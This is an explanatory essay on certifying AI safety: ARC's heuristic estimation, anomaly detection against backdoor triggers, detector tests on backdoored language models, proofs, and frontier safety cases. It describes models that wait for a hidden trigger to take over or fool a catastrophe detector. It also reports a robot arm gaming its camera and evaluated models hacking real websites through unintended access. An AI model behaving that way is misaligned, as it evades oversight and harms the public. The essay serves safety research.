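ARC replies that D should be able to describe inputs that nobody can generate. For example, "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" is a clear description, although no tester can produce such an input. Testers therefore can't sample from this distribution, but an estimator that worked from the description might determine that the model's check would succeed on these inputs, and then predict what the model would do next. The estimated risk could rise from 10⁻³⁰⁵ to nearly 1, which would be a strong training signal.

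However, someone has to think of that distribution. ARC would train an adversary to search for distributions on which the estimated risk is high. Matolcsi expects this to be very hard, because the adversary has to describe a range of realistic inputs and predict that the model will misbehave somewhere among them, without a single example. ARC acknowledges that it will need more sophisticated estimation methods for this case. As of 2025, Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

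One could also look for the model's own belief that the signal will come, since a model that waits for a signal presumably expects to see it. Matolcsi points out that reading a belief a model wants to hide is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem ARC started with. The belief would appear while the model is planning, and estimating averages over many inputs seems a poor way to find it.

### Fooling the catastrophe detector

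If the catastrophe detector C returns 0 for a harmful output, G can estimate C's average perfectly and still miss the harm. Neyman describes a similar failure in *Heuristic Arguments*. OpenAI researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, but the arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. A second camera at another angle would have prevented this, but a capable enough AI might deliberately find a way around any such arrangement.

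Adversarial training can make this worse, because it penalizes the model M only for the catastrophes that C recognizes. ARC's reply is to use mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach that ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates with the diamond in the vault. ARC's plan for combining it with adversarial training has four steps:

1. Make C so robust that M can fool it only by deliberately working out how.
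2. Explain why C returns 0 on the training inputs.
3. Build an anomaly detector A that returns 1 if C returns 0 for a reason that the explanation doesn't cover.
4. Train M to minimize the average of max(C, A), and train D to maximize it.

Fooling C would no longer be enough, because M would also have to make the output look safe for the usual reason.

Neyman explains how A might work. Researchers start with trusted examples on which M does what they want, and find features of its internal activity that explain why it does well. When a new input arrives, A uses only those features to predict whether M will do well. If M gets a high score that the features don't predict, A raises an alarm.

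Looking for statistical outliers in the model's internal activity would be simpler but could miss important differences. Suppose three internal values are each 1 or −1, and their product is always 1 on the trusted examples. An input that makes the product −1 can look normal to a method that checks the values separately or in pairs. Outlier detection may also give directions that hardly affect the model's behavior the same weight as directions that matter more.

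### What counts as an unusual reason

In a conversation with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan described a model that plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over. He asked whether there would be anything unusual to detect on day 50, since the model follows the same plan as before. Xu answered that if training covers only the first 40 days, an explanation of the model's good behavior has to include the fact that its check for "before day 50" always succeeds. On day 50 the check fails, so the explanation no longer applies, and a detector can raise an alarm without predicting what the model will do.

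The same reasoning suggests the most promising answer to the RSA-2048 trigger. The model's check for the right factors fails on every training input. If the check ever succeeds, the usual explanation no longer holds, and the detector can block the output without anyone having to produce the factors beforehand. But this works only if the explanation includes the check, and whether E would find the check is still an open question.

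A detector that flags every such change will also flag harmless ones. For example, Xu pointed out that a model trained in 2023 has never seen the date 2024. For inputs drawn from the same distribution as a million clean examples, Xu expected a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because the examples would already include anything more common. That estimate holds for one kind of harmless surprise, but there may be many. If there are 1,000 kinds, each appearing once in ten million inputs, about 900 will be missing from the examples. The detector would then raise a false alarm on about one input in 11,000.

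New situations are harder still. Filan asked about an AI that must respond to an attempted coup without ever having seen one. Xu hoped that the detector would recognize familiar reasoning in a new setting, just as adding two unusually large numbers uses the same method as adding small ones. Filan objected that a description general enough to cover a new crisis might also cover "wait until you can take over". Xu called the objection "extremely valid", and Matolcsi later made a similar one.

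ARC often studies an easier case that avoids the question of what counts as unusual. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast, smarter model they don't, and an anomaly is any input on which the two would give different answers. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time the fast model takes, so it can't run the slow one. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi is pessimistic about this too. A strong chess program and an exhaustive search may often choose the same moves, but it is hard to see which of their internal steps correspond. An explanation of why they agree might not help detect when the chess program deliberately plays badly.

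All of these proposals need trusted examples on which the model actually behaves well. A deceptive model might have done small, unnoticed harm in the training data, and the detector would then treat that harm as normal. Because M trains against A as well as C, training can also push M to exploit A's mistakes.

### Tests on language models

*A Mike's-Eye View* says that anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but that the author can't explain how it would work. None of the simpler detectors researchers have tested uses the kind of explanation ARC wants.

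*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained both models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. Anomaly detectors were trained on easy questions with four Alice-like names as examples of normal behavior. They were then tested on identifying the Bob-like cases among hard questions with names not in that training set.

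The results use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous case a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For four of the tasks, the average and best results across all the detectors were:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
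| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The results for city populations are hard to interpret, because the correct answers shifted from all "true" on the easy questions to all "false" on the hard ones. The sentiment task had no such extreme shift, and both models had clearly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, but the average detector still did about as well as guessing. The "best" columns are also optimistic, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which detector would work.

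Some detectors could use unlabeled test questions, including anomalous ones. Others had to catch an anomaly the first time it appeared, as they would need to with a deceptive model. The best of these averaged 0.85 across the tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The anomalies were faulty rules with simple triggers, so the experiments don't show how well the detectors would work against intentional deception.

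*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports better results with a method that measures how far trusted data can account for the model's output on a new input, rather than looking for unusual internal activity. The paper's analysis suggests that anomalous outputs depend mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect normal behavior. The method achieved an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every type of language-model backdoor tested, and kept working when attackers had disguised the internal activity well enough to defeat other detectors.

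That is encouraging evidence that a detector can keep working under some adversarial pressure. But 0.98 is not enough for a model with many users. If the scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies also flags about 5% of normal inputs, or about 50,000 false alarms a day at a million daily queries. The evidence also comes mainly from planted backdoors, and the paper describes its results on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary.

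### Proofs under the same pressure

Training against a proven bound can also choose the wrong network. If a proof uses only the separate probabilities of A and B, its upper bound on the risk is 10% for the network in which they are independent and 5% for the one in which they always occur together. Training to lower the bound would again favor the second network, which is more dangerous. The heuristic estimate for that network was 0.25%, which is too low, but the 5% bound is correct, because optimization can exploit the looseness of a valid proof without making its conclusion false.

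A biased author cannot make a sound proof checker accept a formal proof of a false claim. This is a major advantage of formal proofs when the company or AI model that supplies the certificate has a reason to mislead.

No valid proof could show that a model with the RSA-2048 trigger behaves well on every possible input, because those inputs include the correct factors, which would set off the trigger even though nobody knows them. A proof about the model's average behavior could correctly certify a risk of around 10⁻³⁰⁵, but it would be no more useful than the heuristic estimate.

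Proofs offer no more protection than estimates against a model that fools C. Training a model so that C can be proved never to return 1 would reward the model for finding gaps in the specification.

Rounding errors also remain a weak point. Researchers have built networks that mislead even verifiers that are supposed to be complete, meaning able in principle to settle every claim they receive.

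## What kind of safety claim each certificate can support

A certificate supports a claim about one network, but the decision to deploy an AI system depends on many claims. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine such claims in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

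Evidence that supports one safety claim well can be worthless for another. A million test runs without a failure are good evidence that a chatbot rarely insults its users, but they show little about whether it would help someone who has found an unusual way to ask for a weapon.

### What safety cases rest on today

Early safety cases for AI could argue that models were too weak to do serious harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out such an "inability argument" for cyberattacks. If a model can't give attackers useful help, the safety case doesn't need to show that it would refuse to.

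This argument weakens as models improve. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them. The talk is about Anthropic's pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. That report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine routes to catastrophe in 60 pages.

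Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. When the risk is hard to rule out, it expects the argument to combine some of the following:

- restrictions and code review that limit a model's opportunities for sabotage
- tests showing that the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which would usually have to go unnoticed
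- monitoring of what the model does inside the company
- evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

The list includes neither formal proofs nor heuristic estimates. In 2024 AISI observed that most frontier developers weren't using methods based on formal proof, and that nobody knew whether those methods could scale to frontier models.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Several of the others rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, alignment tests and internal monitoring. If the first claim is false, clean results from the tests and monitoring are much weaker evidence. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk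 Report* that Anthropic accepts this.

Anthropic also splits each risk into three factors: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Multiplying them is valid only if each factor is estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened. thezvi argues that pervasive misalignment could exist only if nobody had detected it, so safeguards would be unlikely to stop it. Suppose such misalignment has a 1% chance of existing, and safeguards miss 10% of ordinary problems. Multiplying gives a risk of 0.1%, but if safeguards always miss misalignment that has escaped detection, the risk is 1%. Anthropic partly allows for this dependence by calling such harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A heuristic estimator produces the same kind of error when it treats quantities as independent even though they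 share an input.

Monitoring can also miss things. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases. According to thezvi, Anthropic found out only in a later review that it began after incidents at OpenAI.

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So the safety cases developers write today are already defeasible, since new considerations changed this one.

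Outsiders have limited means of checking these cases. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report with access to some non-public material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

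METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a broader approach, assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and might manipulate the evidence. Evidence that people can check without trusting its source would then be more valuable. People can check a formal proof this way, but not a heuristic estimate, because a one-sided explanation can skew the estimate.

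The table compares both with a clean sampled test, meaning N runs without a catastrophe.

| Evidence | What it asserts | What it assumes | How it fails | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sampled test | The catastrophe rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence | The test inputs come from the same distribution as real ones | Real inputs differ from the test inputs, or the bound is too weak for the claim | A weak bound is obvious; a difference in inputs may show only after deployment |
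| Sound proof | The formal statement is true | The checker is correct, and the statement matches the real system and the intended claim | The bound is too loose, or the statement omits the real danger | A loose bound is obvious; a bad statement isn't |
| Heuristic estimate | This is the best guess, given the structure pointed out so far | No overlooked structure changes the answer much | An overlooked relation makes the estimate too high or too low | Only if the error is large enough to measure by sampling, or someone finds the relation |

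All three also miss any harm that the catastrophe detector C doesn't recognize.

The last column is the best guide to which claims each kind of evidence can support. A developer who needs a bound of one in a million but can prove only one in a hundred knows that the safety case is incomplete. If a heuristic estimate is wrongly one in a trillion, the developer can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

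Testers can check an estimated catastrophe rate of one in 1,000 with a few thousand runs, but they can't check an estimate of one in a trillion this way. A high heuristic estimate could therefore justify delaying a release while people investigate, but a low one needs other support before it can justify going ahead.

Sampled tests suit failures that are common enough to measure and mild enough to correct after release. Proofs suit properties that people can define exactly, especially when the system's supplier might be dishonest. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how AI researchers have understood safety cases and illustrates established engineering practice with an argument about two specific hazardous events. Naming the events first makes it easier to see which kind of evidence each one needs.

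### One catastrophe in 1,000 days

Suppose people query a model a billion times a day, and a regulator will accept a catastrophe rate of at most 10⁻¹² per query. That limit allows an average of about one catastrophe every 1,000 days.

A tester would need about 3 × 10¹² runs without a catastrophe to support this rate by sampling. The model would receive that many queries in eight years of use, and the tester would have to run the detector on every output.

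In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three one-in-a-million conditions to hold at once. Treating them as independent gives an estimated catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸, or one catastrophe in 2.7 million years, which is a million times lower than the regulator's limit. But if the conditions always occur together, the model causes 1,000 catastrophes a day.

A sound bound based only on the three separate rates must allow for this, so the regulator would have to reject the model on that evidence, even if the conditions were independent.

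The extreme case is fairly easy to catch. Measuring the three rates takes about three million runs, and if the conditions always occurred together, those runs would probably include a catastrophe. Weaker links are more dangerous because the same runs would almost certainly miss them:

| How often all three conditions hold | Catastrophes at a billion queries a day | Chance that three million runs show none |
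|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁸ (independent) | One in 2.7 million years | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | One in 1,000 days | Almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | One a day | 99.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ (always together) | 1,000 a day | 5% |

In the third row, the true rate is a billion times the estimate and 1,000 times the regulator's limit, even though the conditions look independent in testing. When one condition holds, the other two both hold only one time in 1,000.

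The estimate has a large margin, though. The developer only has to show that the three conditions coincide at most once in a trillion inputs, so a proof that two of them are independent would be enough. Those two would hold together with probability 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹², and requiring a third condition can't make a catastrophe more likely. Such a proof might be feasible if, for example, the two conditions depended on separate random parts of the input.

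This bound depends on the accuracy of the two rates used to calculate it. If testers saw each condition three times in three million runs, each rate could be as high as 2.6 in a million at 95% confidence, which would raise the bound to about 7 × 10⁻¹², or one catastrophe in 150 days. The chance that both upper limits are correct may be as low as 90%. The proof of independence is still certain, but the conclusion has a statistical error and depends on the test inputs being representative. The testers could reduce the error with more runs, and would need far fewer than 3 × 10¹².

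### Proving that an estimator is usually right

We can also combine the methods by proving something about the estimator. Wu and colleagues proved that their estimator is accurate on average over wide networks with random weights. This doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for the particular network a safety case is about.

A bound on the average error over a class of networks limits how many of them can have large errors. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, at most 1% of the networks can have an error above 0.1. This is like quality control in a factory, which certifies the production process and accepts that some items will be faulty. ARC hopes for a guarantee of this kind, averaged over the randomness in training.

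For a rate of 10⁻¹², the same reasoning requires a typical error of 10⁻¹³ to ensure that at most 1% of networks have an error above 10⁻¹². If the true rates are around 10⁻¹², an estimator no more efficient than sampling would need as much computation as 10¹⁴ runs, about 30 times as much as the clean test. The combination is therefore useful for rare catastrophes only if the estimator is much more efficient than sampling. The theorem also gives no numerical limit for any particular network, because it leaves a constant unspecified and describes what happens as networks get wider.

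The guarantee depends on the network being a typical draw from the class. If a company trains 100 networks and submits the one with the lowest estimate, the 1% figure no longer applies to that network. The question, or context, has to be typical too. ARC doesn't require its estimator to be accurate in every context, because a context could contain an arbitrary program, and the explanation can't account for what that program does. A regulator who asks about one particular catastrophe isn't choosing a context at random, so the guarantee may not cover that question.

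### Proving the critical parts

Developers could also prove properties of a few small components and estimate the rest. For example, the proposed DNA synthesizer would make only sequences that a regulator has signed. A proof could cover the program that checks signatures, which is far smaller than the AI model sending the orders. If the proof is sound, an unsigned sequence can't pass the check, whatever the model's weights are.

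The model might still cause harm by another route, such as persuading a person to make the sequence elsewhere. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks from each route. If the proof rules out the route it covers and a heuristic estimate puts the combined risk from the others at 10⁻⁹, the total risk is estimated to be at most 10⁻⁹. This estimate can be wrong in the same ways as any other heuristic estimate, although it has fewer routes to cover.

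If a catastrophe can happen only when the model misbehaves and the checker also fails, a proof that the checker never fails is enough to rule it out, even if estimates of the model's behavior are wrong. Developers therefore get the most from a proof when they can design the system so that no catastrophe can happen unless the proven component fails. Nobody knows how to do this for an AI that mainly talks to people.

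### Bounding the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind the guaranteed safe AI proposal, has worked with colleagues on guarantees that are probabilistic from the start. Their 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* considers a guardrail that calculates an upper bound on the probability that each proposed action of an AI will violate a safety specification, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

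The calculation uses a set of hypotheses about the world, each with a starting probability. Hypotheses that predict incoming data well become more probable. Since nobody knows which hypothesis is true, the guardrail searches for one that is plausible and pessimistic, rather than averaging the predictions of all the hypotheses.

A theorem about Bayesian updating gives a threshold for which hypotheses count as plausible. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the chance that its probability ever falls below δw as data arrive is at most δ. Suppose w is at least 1% and we choose δ = 1%. The guardrail then keeps every hypothesis whose probability is at least 0.01% and uses the highest risk that any of them predicts as its bound. With probability at least 99%, the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, so the bound is correct.

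In the example with three conditions, suppose one hypothesis is that the conditions are independent, and another, with a starting probability of 1%, is that they coincide once in a billion inputs. Three million clean runs barely change the second hypothesis's probability, so the bound stays at 10⁻⁹. This is more cautious than the heuristic estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ and much tighter than the sound bound of 10⁻⁶. About 4.6 billion clean runs would rule out the second hypothesis, but a hypothesis with a slightly weaker link could take its place. Lowering the bound to 10⁻¹² this way would take about as many runs as ordinary sampling.

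Evidence from the model's weights could rule out such links faster. A proof would add no uncertainty beyond its own assumptions, but a relation overlooked in a heuristic argument could lead the guardrail to discard the true hypothesis, and the 99% guarantee would no longer hold.

Someone also has to choose the hypotheses and their starting probabilities. If the set doesn't include the true hypothesis, the theorem doesn't apply, and the guardrail could approve a dangerous action because every hypothesis it considered predicted a low risk.
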